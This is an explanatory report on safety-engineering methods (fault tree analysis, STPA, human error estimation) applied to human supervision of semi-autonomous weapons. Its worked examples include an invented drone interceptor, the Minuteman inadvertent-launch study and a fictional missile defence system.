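# Hazard analysis and human control in semi-autonomous weapon systems

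## Engagement decisions, hazards and the human supervisor

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, should engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The system does much of the other work, such as searching for, tracking and sorting possible targets, and steering the weapon. Many homing missiles, air-defence batteries and remotely piloted aircraft are semi-autonomous. The person in charge may have anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes to intervene.

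Safety engineers study how systems unintentionally harm people and how design, operating rules or crew training could prevent it. They developed their methods for missiles, aircraft and power stations. The same methods apply to weapons with one adjustment: because weapons are meant to destroy things, the aim is to prevent wrongful engagements rather than all destruction. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls these "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

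The human supervisor watches the automated system and can authorise, correct or stop it. Public debate about these weapons often focuses on whether a supervisor is present. An engineer also needs to know which decisions the supervisor makes, what the supervisor can see when making them, and whether an order to stop would arrive in time.

### The decisions in one engagement

Figures for real systems are classified, so the calculations here use an invented one. Suppose an airfield keeps an interceptor, a small guided aircraft that destroys hostile drones by flying into them. A radar detects objects in the air and keeps a track of each one, a running record of its position and course. A camera turns towards the tracked object, and a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels it "hostile drone", "other aircraft" or "bird". One supervisor, in a control room some distance away,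 sees the track, the picture and the label on a screen and authorises or refuses each launch. The supervisor can still abort after launch.

In this invented example, the interceptor takes 12 seconds from release to impact. An abort command works only if it reaches the interceptor at least 2 seconds before impact. The radio link takes 1 second in each direction.

Even this small system involves eight separate decisions.

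| Decision | What it settles | Who or what makes it at the invented airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether anything is there | Radar |
| Track | Whether successive detections belong to one object, and where it is going | Radar |
| Identify | What the object is, and whose | Classifier, with the picture open to the supervisor |
| Select | Which object to attack, if any | Supervisor |
| Authorise | Whether force against it is permissible now | Supervisor |
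| Release | The moment of launch | Software, once the supervisor has authorised |
| Abort | Whether to break off | Supervisor, until 2 seconds before impact |
| Change mode | What the software may do from now on | Supervisor, who switches between standby and armed |

Each decision relies on the ones before it, so a supervisor can weigh an authorisation carefully and still get it wrong because the identification was wrong. Selection and authorisation answer different questions, although operators often make both decisions with one press of a button. An operator may have correctly selected an enemy aircraft at a moment when the rules forbid firing on it. A change of mode also belongs on the list, though it looks routine and is easy to overlook, because it partly decides every engagement until somebody changes the mode back.

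### Three classes of weapon

The US definitions classify weapons by who selects the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 with three relevant definitions.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

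Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a weapon into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a specific group, and the weapon is autonomous even if the order was deliberate.

The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate many functions other than target selection. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in its last seconds. In the table's terms, detection, tracking, identification and release can all be automatic. The hypothetical airfield interceptor is semi-autonomous because the supervisor picks each object. If an update added a mode in which the software launched at anything labelled hostile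 unless the supervisor objected, the interceptor would become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, even with the same hardware and supervisor.

The semi-autonomous class also includes "fire and forget" munitions, which search for their target after launch. The operator relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on, so human control is exercised almost entirely before launch. The definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon requires that a person be able to stop it, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not. A person can therefore have less power to stop a semi-autonomous weapon than an operator-supervised one, even though the semi-autonomous weapon is classed as less autonomous.

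The Department of Defense used the term "human-supervised" in 2012 and now uses "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new definition of an autonomous weapon had also dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change seems stylistic, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger change may follow. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that calls for a rewrite of the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to issue the update ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). The deadline fell in early September 2026, and a new text could alter any of the definitions above. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous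 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors an update over an overhaul, though he also sees a critical gap because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Engineers judge safety separately from the three classes, by starting with the outcomes they want to avoid and working backwards. The terms used here come from Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on hazard analysis.

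A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. At the airfield, losses include the death or injury of people who are not attacking it, the destruction of a friendly or civil aircraft, and damage to the airfield by a hostile drone. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies from it also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's designers cannot control. The analysis starts with the release because they can control it.

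Two hazards will do for the interceptor:

- H1: the interceptor is in flight towards an aircraft that is not a hostile drone.
- H2: a hostile drone is over the airfield and no engagement is under way.

Neither hazard statement includes a cause. "The classifier is wrong" is a possible cause of H1, and an analyst who wrote it down as the hazard would be likely to overlook the other ways H1 could arise. Leveson and Thomas also advise against describing hazards with words such as "unsafe", "accidental" and "unintended", which leave the actual condition unstated. By that advice, the Pentagon's "unintended engagement" is adequate as the name of an outcome but would make a poor hazard, because it does not specify what is flying towards what.

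A safety constraint is a condition the system must enforce to avoid a hazard. The simplest kind forbids the hazard itself, so the interceptor must not fly towards anything except a hostile drone. A second kind applies once the hazard has arisen. If the interceptor is flying towards some other aircraft, someone or something must detect this and turn the interceptor away before impact, which is why an abort command is required.

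Reducing the risk of H1 can increase the risk of H2. An interceptor that never launches satisfies the first constraint but leaves the airfield unprotected. The Department of Defense addresses this in its definition of failure, explaining that reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging. A human supervisor at the airfield faces the same trade-off, so the analysis should include the protection lost under a rule of only "when in doubt, refuse."

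### The fault tree

Fault tree analysis, the older of the two methods, starts from one unwanted event. The engineer lists what could cause it, then repeats the step for each cause until reaching basic events, which need no further breakdown. An OR gate shows that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above, while an AND gate shows that all of them must occur together.

A small tree for the interceptor might look like this:

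- Top event: the interceptor destroys a friendly aircraft near the airfield. AND gate:
  - The supervisor authorises a launch at it. AND gate:
    - The classifier labels it "hostile drone".
    - The supervisor accepts the label.
  - No abort takes effect. OR gate:
    - The supervisor does not notice the mistake.
    - The radio link drops.
    - The abort command arrives too late.

A real tree would have more branches, including one for a launch that nobody authorised, but this one is enough to show the minimal cut sets, which are what engineers want from a fault tree. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and every event in the set is needed. This tree has three, each made up of a wrong label, a supervisor who accepts it, and one of the three reasons why no abort takes effect. No single basic event is enough to destroy the aircraft, and people draw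 fault trees to get this sort of reassurance. Given a probability for each basic event, the engineer can also calculate the probability of the top event.

The calculation is simplest when the basic events are independent, but at the airfield they may well not be. Glare on the camera lens could produce the wrong label, lead the supervisor to accept it, and keep the supervisor from noticing the error afterwards. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that had been treated as independent.

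Leveson and Thomas object more broadly. Probabilities suit events that behave randomly, as valve wear roughly does, and they argue that neither software nor people behave this way. Flawed software will fail every time the triggering circumstances arise. Their claim about people is more open to dispute, since specialists in human reliability have long estimated error rates for particular tasks, though with wide margins.

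### Control loops and STPA

Leveson's alternative is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. An accident happens when nobody and nothing enforces a necessary constraint, and a broken part is one possible cause.

The basic unit of the model is the control loop, in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process, and uses some rule or habit to choose commands based on it. At the airfield, the supervisor is a controller whose commands are to authorise, to abort and to change the mode. The feedback is what appears on the screen, and the process model is what the supervisor currently believes the object to be. If the supervisor wrongly believes the object is hostile,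 an authorisation can follow every rule and still be a mistake.

Poor feedback can lead competent, careful people to give bad commands. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which the brake pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals held up in the certified aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots didn't feel the stop and kept pressing. Stronger pedals or a reprimand would not have restored the missing feedback.

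Engineers stack such loops into a control structure, with authority running downwards and feedback upwards. A commander is above the supervisor, who is above the launch software, which is above the interceptor. In the diagram, an arrow down from one box to the next means only that commands can be sent. Leveson and Thomas write that the diagram "does not assume obedience". It also doesn't imply that feedback is prompt or accurate.

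STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method of hazard analysis that rests on this model. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through every command and work out in what circumstances it would create a hazard.
4. Work out why a controller might give such a command, and why a safe command might fail to take effect.

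The third step produces a list of unsafe control actions, and Leveson and Thomas recognise four types, which they describe as provably complete. The interceptor offers an example of each:

- Someone withholds a command that the situation needs. The supervisor sends no abort while the interceptor flies towards a friendly aircraft.
- Someone gives a command that creates the hazard. The supervisor authorises a launch at a friendly aircraft.
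- The command comes too early, too late or out of order. The abort reaches the interceptor 1 second before impact.
- A command with a duration stops too soon or goes on too long. The supervisor leaves the launcher armed after the last hostile drone has gone and friendly aircraft are coming back.

Two of the handbook's rules bear directly on human supervision. First, the description of an unsafe control action must give the true state of the world, and the controller's mistaken belief about it belongs in step four, as a cause. Second, a later safeguard does not remove an unsafe control action from the list, because STPA is a worst-case method and assumes that the safeguard fails. Analysts should therefore still ask how a wrongful authorisation could occur, even though the supervisor can abort, and how the classifier could apply the wrong label, even though a supervisor must authorise the engagement.

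### Accidents in which nothing failed

Fault tree analysis usually identifies combinations of failures. STPA covers those and also accidents in which every part did what its specification required. In one of the handbook's cases, some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a planned test called for one pilot to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. The pilot aimed and fired as instructed, but an antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software, working as designed, fired a live missile from a better position.

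In Leveson and Thomas's account, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander followed the same pattern. The sensors on its landing legs normally gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not include this behaviour. The software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

Suppose, for example, that the airfield's own staff buy a survey drone of a model that attackers also use, and the classifier's specification lists that model as hostile. When the drone takes off, the classifier labels it hostile, as its designers intended for that model. The supervisor sees a clear picture that agrees with the label and authorises the engagement, and the interceptor destroys the drone. The event in the fault tree branch "the classifier labels it 'hostile drone'" has occurred, but an engineer who had listed only blurred images and sensor faults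 under that branch would not have foreseen how.

In these cases, "nothing failed" means only that no component departed from its specification. The Department of Defense defines failure far more broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys, degraded communications and unanticipated battlefield situations. Its definition would probably cover both the live missile and the survey drone. A fault tree could include them too, since an engineer can attach any event to a gate, but looking for things that break does not naturally lead the engineer to consider a feature that works. Step three of STPA makes this more likely because the engineer takes the command "fire" and asks in what circumstances firing would be hazardous.

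Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons they refer to, STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found and many others, at much lower cost. They are advocates of the method, and they direct readers to STPA workshops for details of the comparisons, so their claim is a reason to try STPA but not independent proof. STPA also deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, which an official with money to fix only two problems out of forty will want to know.

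### "A human is in the loop"

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military had revised in April. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisages later systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Both phrases identify who initiates an action and who monitors it, as a diagram of a control structure would, but they omit the factors that determine whether the human can prevent a wrongful engagement.

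One of them is time. In the survey drone example, the supervisor might authorise the launch and then learn from a colleague that the survey team is flying today. The interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the drone, and the abort must arrive 2 seconds before that. With a delay of d seconds in each direction on the link, the supervisor has 10 − 2d seconds to see what is happening, understand it and press the button. That leaves 8 seconds at a delay of 1 second and 2 seconds at a delay of 4. At a delay of 5 seconds, the supervisor can no longer abort in time, although the button still lights up and a human is still in the loop. According to the same report, under the new doctrine AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle". If this leaves the supervisor less time, the official's statement stays true, but the supervisor has less power to stop anything.

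More time would not help a supervisor who has no new information. Without the colleague, everything on the screen is consistent: the track is real, the picture is sharp and the label matches the picture. The supervisor could study it for ten minutes and authorise with more confidence than before. Evidence from another source, such as the airfield's own flight schedule, would change the decision, but the invented design gives the supervisor no such feed. The authority to refuse is therefore of little use, because the supervisor has no way to tell when to refuse.

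The Department of Defense requires more than for an operator to be present. Its directive calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, and that give transparent feedback on system status. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cover the commands and feedback in the loop, and they rule out some bad designs. But a supervisor needs to know more than the system's status. At the invented airfield, the display could report, correctly and in plain language, that the radar, link and interceptor were working and that the engagement was proceeding as authorised, while the interceptor closed on the survey drone.

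## The Minuteman study and the fault tree

In the early 1960s the US Air Force was installing Minuteman nuclear missiles in underground silos and wanted to know how likely one was to launch by accident. A committee met on the subject in August 1961, and its papers (Fletcher Committee, 2016) list a study from the end of that month on "possible increased protection against inadvertent launch". The Air Force also hired Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, to study the launch control system, the electronics and cables that carried commands from the crews to the missiles. According to *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000), H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree for this purpose in about 1961, with A. Mearns.

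Bell's engineers dated their study 15 September 1962. Two of its sections survive as reprints in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, and they introduce the method with the example of a domestic water heater. A gas burner heats the tank, a controller turns off the gas when the water is hot enough, and a relief valve lets out the pressure if the gas stays on. The tank bursts (F) only if the relief valve sticks (A) and the gas stays on. Any of three faults can keep the gas on: the temperature sensor does not trigger the controller (B), the controller does not operate the gas valve (C), or the gas valve does not close (D). In Boolean algebra, where multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, this is F = A(B + C + D).

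The engineers chose ignition of the missile's first stage as the top event, regardless of what happened afterwards. An explosion inside a closed silo therefore counted as an inadvertent launch, as did a complete flight. The engineers then worked down through the equipment, from functions to individual circuits.

One branch covered the launch enable system, a safeguard that the Air Force had added to reduce the risk of an accidental launch. Its designers did not want to give an enemy a new way to disable the missiles, so they made it arm itself when it failed. As a result, many single faults could remove the safeguard, and its branch of the tree has many OR gates. The same conflict between launching wrongly and failing to launch when needed arises at the airfield.

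Boeing later added a second top event, the "faulty launch", in which a crew authorises the launch but an armed warhead lands outside the permitted area. Neither top event covers a crew that launches correctly in response to a false warning. Boeing excluded "human intervention" from its definition of a fault, and its ground rules assumed a system that was "properly connected and properly operated". The main concern with semi-autonomous weapons is an engagement that somebody authorised by mistake, so a fault tree for these weapons has to include what people do.

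### How the method spread

Ericson writes that Dave Haasl, an engineer at Boeing, recognised the value of the method in 1963, and that Boeing applied it to the whole missile from 1964. Seven companies, including Boeing, were to draw fault trees for their own equipment, and Boeing was to combine them. Engineers presented the first technical papers on the method at a conference in Seattle in June 1965. Boeing began using fault trees for commercial aircraft in about 1966. The nuclear power industry adopted them in the 1970s and the chemical industry in the 1980s.

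The nuclear industry's experience showed how far to trust calculated risks. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission used fault trees to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown, an accident that had never happened. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they had too little data for firm results but presented very low probabilities with great assurance. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised their method but called some of their calculations "indefensible". The NRC accepted the criticism. Two months later, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen and Levine had identified as significant contributors to the risk.

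The structure of their trees had held up better than the probabilities. Bell's engineers had expected this in 1962, when they warned that their figures "are not sacred" but said they were useful for finding the critical parts of a system. The Lewis review also recommended that the commission use fault trees more widely. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) followed that advice and turned a course for the commission's staff and contractors into a textbook. Haasl was a co-author.

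### Products, sums and cut sets

The arithmetic rests on two rules. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. For independent events, the probability at an AND gate is the product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

At an OR gate it is the sum, less the overlap, which the sum counts twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When both events are rare, the overlap is tiny. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.01, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.0199, and the plain sum is 0.02. Bell's engineers used the plain sum throughout, which slightly overestimates the probability.

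To find the minimal cut sets, the engineer starts from the top event, replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain, and multiplies out the brackets. For the water heater, this gives F = AB + AC + AD, which is three cut sets of two events each. All three contain A, the stuck relief valve, so that valve is the obvious part to inspect.

Larger trees often contain the same event in several places, and two further rules remove the repetition. The first is A × A = A, because requiring the same event twice is no stricter than requiring it once. The second is A + AB = A, because if A is enough by itself, the combination of A and B adds nothing.

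Skipping this step can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose the top event requires (A or B) and (A and C), and that A, B and C each have a probability of 0.01. Multiplying gate by gate gives 0.02 × 0.0001, or 0.000002. But the expression reduces to (A and C), which has a probability of 0.0001, fifty times higher. Boeing proved that the gate-by-gate result is always too low when branches with a shared event meet at an AND gate. At an OR gate, it is correct or too high.

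### The supervisor as an AND gate

The airfield's tree can now include the supervisor. It needs six basic events, one of which, a launch that nobody authorised, the smaller tree in the previous section left out:

- L: the classifier labels a friendly aircraft "hostile drone".
- S: the supervisor accepts the label and authorises the launch.
- W: the software launches the interceptor without authorisation.
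- N: the supervisor does not notice the mistake after launch.
- R: the radio link drops.
- T: the abort command arrives too late.

A launch at the friendly aircraft requires either L and S together or W alone. The aircraft is lost if, in addition, no abort takes effect:

Top event = (LS + W)(N + R + T)

The authorisation step appears as the S in LS. Without it, a wrong label would be enough to launch the interceptor. Multiplying out gives six minimal cut sets (LSN, LSR, LST, WN, WR and WT), each with at least two events.

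That changes when the friendly aircraft is very close. If the flight lasts only 3 seconds, the abort must arrive within the first second, but the radio link alone takes 2 seconds for the round trip. No abort can work, so the second bracket is always true and drops out, leaving LS + W. W is now a single-event cut set, so the software's decision to release the interceptor is enough to destroy the aircraft, and no person can veto it. If the airfield also introduced a mode in which the software launched immediately at anything labelled hostile, S would drop out too. L would then become a second single-event cut set, and nobody could veto the classifier's identification.

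Looking for single-event cut sets is therefore a quick way to find the decisions that a machine makes alone, and it requires no probabilities. The remedy for W might be an interlock, a separate circuit that keeps the launcher disabled until the supervisor closes a switch. An unauthorised launch would then need two faults. The protection gained by adding a person or an interlock to an AND gate depends on how likely the second event is once the first has happened.

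### When one picture misleads both

Suppose the classifier mislabels a friendly aircraft with probability 0.02 and the supervisor wrongly approves the launch with probability 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the probability of a wrongful launch is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Out of 1,000 friendly aircraft, the classifier mislabels 20 on average, and the supervisor approves a launch at 1 of them.

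But the supervisor and the classifier rely on the same camera. Suppose that whenever the classifier is wrong, glare or an odd viewing angle has also made the aircraft look like a drone to the supervisor, who then approves with probability 0.6. The probability of two dependent events both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Here that is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, or 12 aircraft in 1,000. The risk is twelve times higher, although the classifier's accuracy and the fault tree are unchanged.

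The algebra shows why a common-cause failure like this one is so damaging. If glare (G) always caused all three events in the cut set LSN, G could replace each of them. The set would become G × G × G, which equals G, a single-event cut set, so glare alone would defeat all three safeguards. An analyst who drew the events separately, without asking what might cause them all, would miss this.

Real cases usually fall between independence and total dependence. If misleading pictures account for a quarter of the wrong labels, and the supervisor's error rate stays at 0.05 for the rest, the overall probability is 0.02 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.00375. Training that halved the supervisor's errors on clear pictures would reduce this by only a tenth. Giving the supervisor the flight schedule could do far more, because it would help with the misleading pictures that cause most of the wrongful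 launches.

### Human error probabilities

So far the 0.05 has been an assumption. Engineers have tried to measure such figures since the 1960s, and the best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories developed it for work on nuclear weapons, and Swain and Henry Guttmann published a full handbook for nuclear power plants in 1983. The analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a meter or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each, and then adjusts the probabilities for stress, experience and equipment design.

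THERP also corrects for dependence between errors. Suppose the airfield adds a second supervisor, who must confirm each authorisation and who would wrongly approve with probability 0.05 if working alone. If the two supervisors' errors were independent, the second supervisor would cut the risk from 0.001 to 0.00005. But this person sees the same screen and knows that a colleague has already approved. For what THERP calls high dependence, the probability of a second error after a first is (1 + p)/2, where p is the error probability in isolation. Here that is 0.525, so the second supervisor only roughly halves the risk, to about 0.0005.

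Choosing the level of dependence is the hard part, and it is largely a matter of judgement. Boeing had similar trouble quantifying human performance in general. Its booklet on aircraft design, *Fault Tree for Safety*, describes using flight simulators to collect data on crews and calls finding numerical values "a slow and sometimes painful process".

The process is harder still for weapons. Nuclear plant operators carry out many routine steps, often from written procedures, and their errors can be counted. A supervisor at the airfield might serve for years without seeing the classifier label a friendly aircraft hostile. A crew would have to handle about 60 such cases without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that its error probability was below 0.05. If the classifier mislabelled one friendly aircraft in 50 as hostile, the airfield would need to track about 3,000 friendly aircraft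 to collect 60 cases.

An exercise could supply 60 cases in a few days, but the supervisors would know that nobody could die and might expect a trick. Under attack, they would have less time and more reason to fear hesitating. They might also rely on the machine's label without checking it (automation bias). To account for stress, the THERP handbook suggests an error probability of about one in four, with a wide margin of uncertainty, for a skilled operator diagnosing a problem under extreme stress. That figure came mostly from expert judgement, and it cannot account for what a particular picture looks like. The same supervisor, equally stressed, might be wrong one time in 20 with a clear picture and 12 times in 20 with a misleading one.

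An analyst can still use a range. If the design is acceptable when the supervisor's error probability is 0.05 but unacceptable when it is 0.6, its safety depends on a figure nobody knows. Changing the design would be better than arguing over the estimate.

### Order and timing

Critics also object that a fault tree shows which events must occur together but not when they occur. Bell's engineers had already partly addressed this by pointing out that the water tank is more likely to burst if the relief valve sticks before the gas fails to turn off. If the gas fails to turn off while the valve still works, water floods the basement and the household notices in time.

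They also calculated how much such warnings help. If an accident requires two components to be broken at once, and each can fail unnoticed, then detecting and repairing one component's failures immediately cuts the probability of an accident by about half, because the accident can then happen only if the other component fails first. Inspecting one component once, halfway through the period, cuts the probability by 25 percent, and nine evenly spaced inspections cut it by 45 percent. The reduction is the same whether the inspector checks the more reliable component or the less reliable one. At the airfield, a radio link that fails unnoticed before launch resembles the stuck relief valve, so it makes sense to test the link regularly.

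A fuller treatment of time, called kinetic tree theory, came almost ten years after Watson's work, according to *An introduction to fault tree analysis*, a university tutorial. From the early 1990s, Joanne Bechta Dugan and others developed dynamic fault trees, which add gates for sequences and for spare parts that take over when others fail. One such gate, the priority AND, already appears in Boeing's booklet. It produces an output only if its inputs occur in a set order, whereas order doesn't matter for an ordinary AND gate. For the interceptor, the inputs would be "the last moment for an abort passes" and "the supervisor presses abort". The aircraft is lost if they occur in that order, but may be saved if the supervisor presses abort first.

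Software usually calculates the result by listing every state the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The list grows quickly as the system gets larger. Dynamic trees are a good answer to the objection about timing, but they do not help with design errors that nobody has thought to put in the tree.

### Comparisons with STPA

STPA, the control-based method, is meant to find such errors. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested whether it does so better than the older methods. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three teams of seven, analysed three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each team used a different method on each system, and no two teams used the same method on the same system. The third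 method was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst starts from each component and works out how it could fail and what would follow.

The teams had two hours per task to write down safety requirements for the software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements, sorted them into types and recorded the time taken.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
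|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The teams reported nearly twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees, and took about a third more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found the differences in effectiveness and efficiency statistically significant. The students found the methods about equally easy to use.

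The result favours STPA, but for a narrow task. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, so they measure how much each method contributed to the combined findings, not how many of the real dangers it found. The types in the second column came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have suited STPA. The experiment produced only nine team reports, three for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. No team analysed a weapon or the decisions of a human supervisor.

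Other comparisons leave the same gap. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft braking system and compared the result with a standard aviation safety process that includes fault trees. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations, but STPA's developers made the comparison themselves. Two experiments by Mouaffo and colleagues, with 14 and 27 participants, compared different kinds of fault tree but did not include STPA. The smaller group found dynamic trees more applicable and quicker to use than another type that models changes of state.

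None of these studies tested the two methods together, although they complement each other. STPA is better suited to finding scenarios, and a fault tree can show which ones deserve attention first. For example, STPA can identify the scenario in which the airfield flies its survey drone, a model that the classifier lists as hostile, and the analyst can then add that scenario to the tree. Since Bell's study, fault trees have had a symbol for events expected in normal operation, such as the survey flight.

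The classifier's specification guarantees that it will mislabel the survey drone whenever the drone is in the air. A supervisor who hasn't been told about the flight will probably authorise the launch and, for the same reason, not abort it. The cut set therefore shrinks to one event, the failure to tell the supervisor. If the staff forget to announce one flight in 50, the probability of losing the drone is about 0.02 per flight, even if every component works as specified.

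## Control-structure analysis of US missile defence

Bell's engineers had studied how a Minuteman missile might launch inadvertently. Some forty years later, the US Missile Defense Agency faced the same question about interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. It was joining them with radars, ships and command posts into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System. Many of these parts had been developed separately, and each had its own safety programme, but connecting them created new ways for one part to send another the wrong command. The agency therefore assessed the whole system's risk of inadvertent launch before first deploying and field-testing it.

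*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the assessment was done. Steven Pereira was the agency's safety officer for the system, and Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard worked for the contractor Safeware Engineering. They needed a method that would work on a nearly finished design, cover operators and procedures as well as hardware, and consider causes other than component failure. They based it on STPA, which was then only a few years old.

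The analysts explain the method with an invented system, the Fictional Missile Interceptor System. According to Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the example differs from the real system for security reasons, but its problems resemble some that the analysts found in the real one. The example is therefore evidence of the kind of problem they found, but not of any particular fault in American missile defences.

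### From command authority to interceptor

The fictional interceptor destroys an incoming missile by colliding with it. Five controllers form a hierarchy, and each sends commands down and receives feedback.

| Controller | What it controls | Main commands | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command authority | Operators | Doctrine, engagement criteria, training | Results of exercises and war games, readiness |
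| Operators | Fire control computer | Engage target, weapons free, weapons hold, change mode | Tracks, system status, current mode |
| Fire control computer | Launch station | Fire enable, fire disable, interceptor tasking, task cancellation | Replies to commands, system status, launch report |
| Launch station | Flight computer | Task load, arm, make safe, launch, abort | Acknowledgements, test results, health |
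| Flight computer | Interceptor hardware | Arm, make safe, ignite | Whether the hardware is armed or safe, test results |

In a typical engagement, an early warning system reports a launch and the fire control computer directs a radar to track the missile. Once there is enough data to plan an intercept, the operators order the system to engage. The fire control computer works out the interceptor's task and sends it to the launch station, which passes it to the flight computer and runs the launch sequence.

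The operators are three machines away from the rocket motor. Their "weapons free" command permits firing, but its effect depends on how the fire control computer combines it with other conditions. The published diagram shows no abort command from the operators. The nearest thing is "weapons hold", which Pereira and colleagues use as an example of a correct command that comes too late, because the operators might give it after an interceptor has launched.

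The command authority can also contribute to an inadvertent launch. If it cuts back training, the operators may lose the skill to prevent one. Pereira and colleagues class this cutback as a control that stops too soon, alongside software errors.

### The "fire enable" command

The analysts worked from sheets with a blank for every command and every type of unsafe control action. Other blanks prompted them to look for commands that should exist between two components but did not. Their published example is "fire enable", a command that allows the launch station to accept launch tasks. Before receiving this command, the station discards launch tasks and returns an error.

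- If the fire control computer withholds the command, no interceptor launches. An enemy missile might get through, but that was not the hazard under study.
- If it gives the command wrongly, the launch station becomes ready, and other wrong commands could then complete a launch.
- A late command only delays a launch. An early one leaves the launch station ready for longer than necessary, and one that arrives after "fire disable" could leave it ready when it should be off.
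- "Stopped too soon" does not apply, because the command is a single message.

The first entry depends entirely on which hazard is analysed. If the hazard is failing to defend a city under attack, a missing "fire enable" could be the worst entry on the sheet.

After establishing what would be dangerous, the analysts checked the requirements, the design and the test records to find out whether it could happen. In the fictional system, the fire control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and there is at least one active track. The specification did not clearly define "active", so the analysts interviewed the developers. They learned that operators could choose among three criteria for retiring a track: the radar has not seen the object for some time, the predicted moment of impact has passed, or an intercept has been confirmed. Operators could also switch off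 all three. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an operator who entered "weapons free" by mistake would enable firing with no threat in the sky.

Another scenario arose from routine testing, in which crews replace the flight computer with a simulator. The launch station reports whether it has only simulators attached or any live interceptors, and the fire control computer warns the operator if this changes. The report takes a moment to arrive, and in that time a "fire enable" command intended for the test could reach a launch station with live interceptors.

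Leveson's lecture slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* add a case in which the fire control computer sends "fire enable", then finds that the track is spurious and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel by separate paths, so "fire disable" may arrive first, leaving the launch station enabled.

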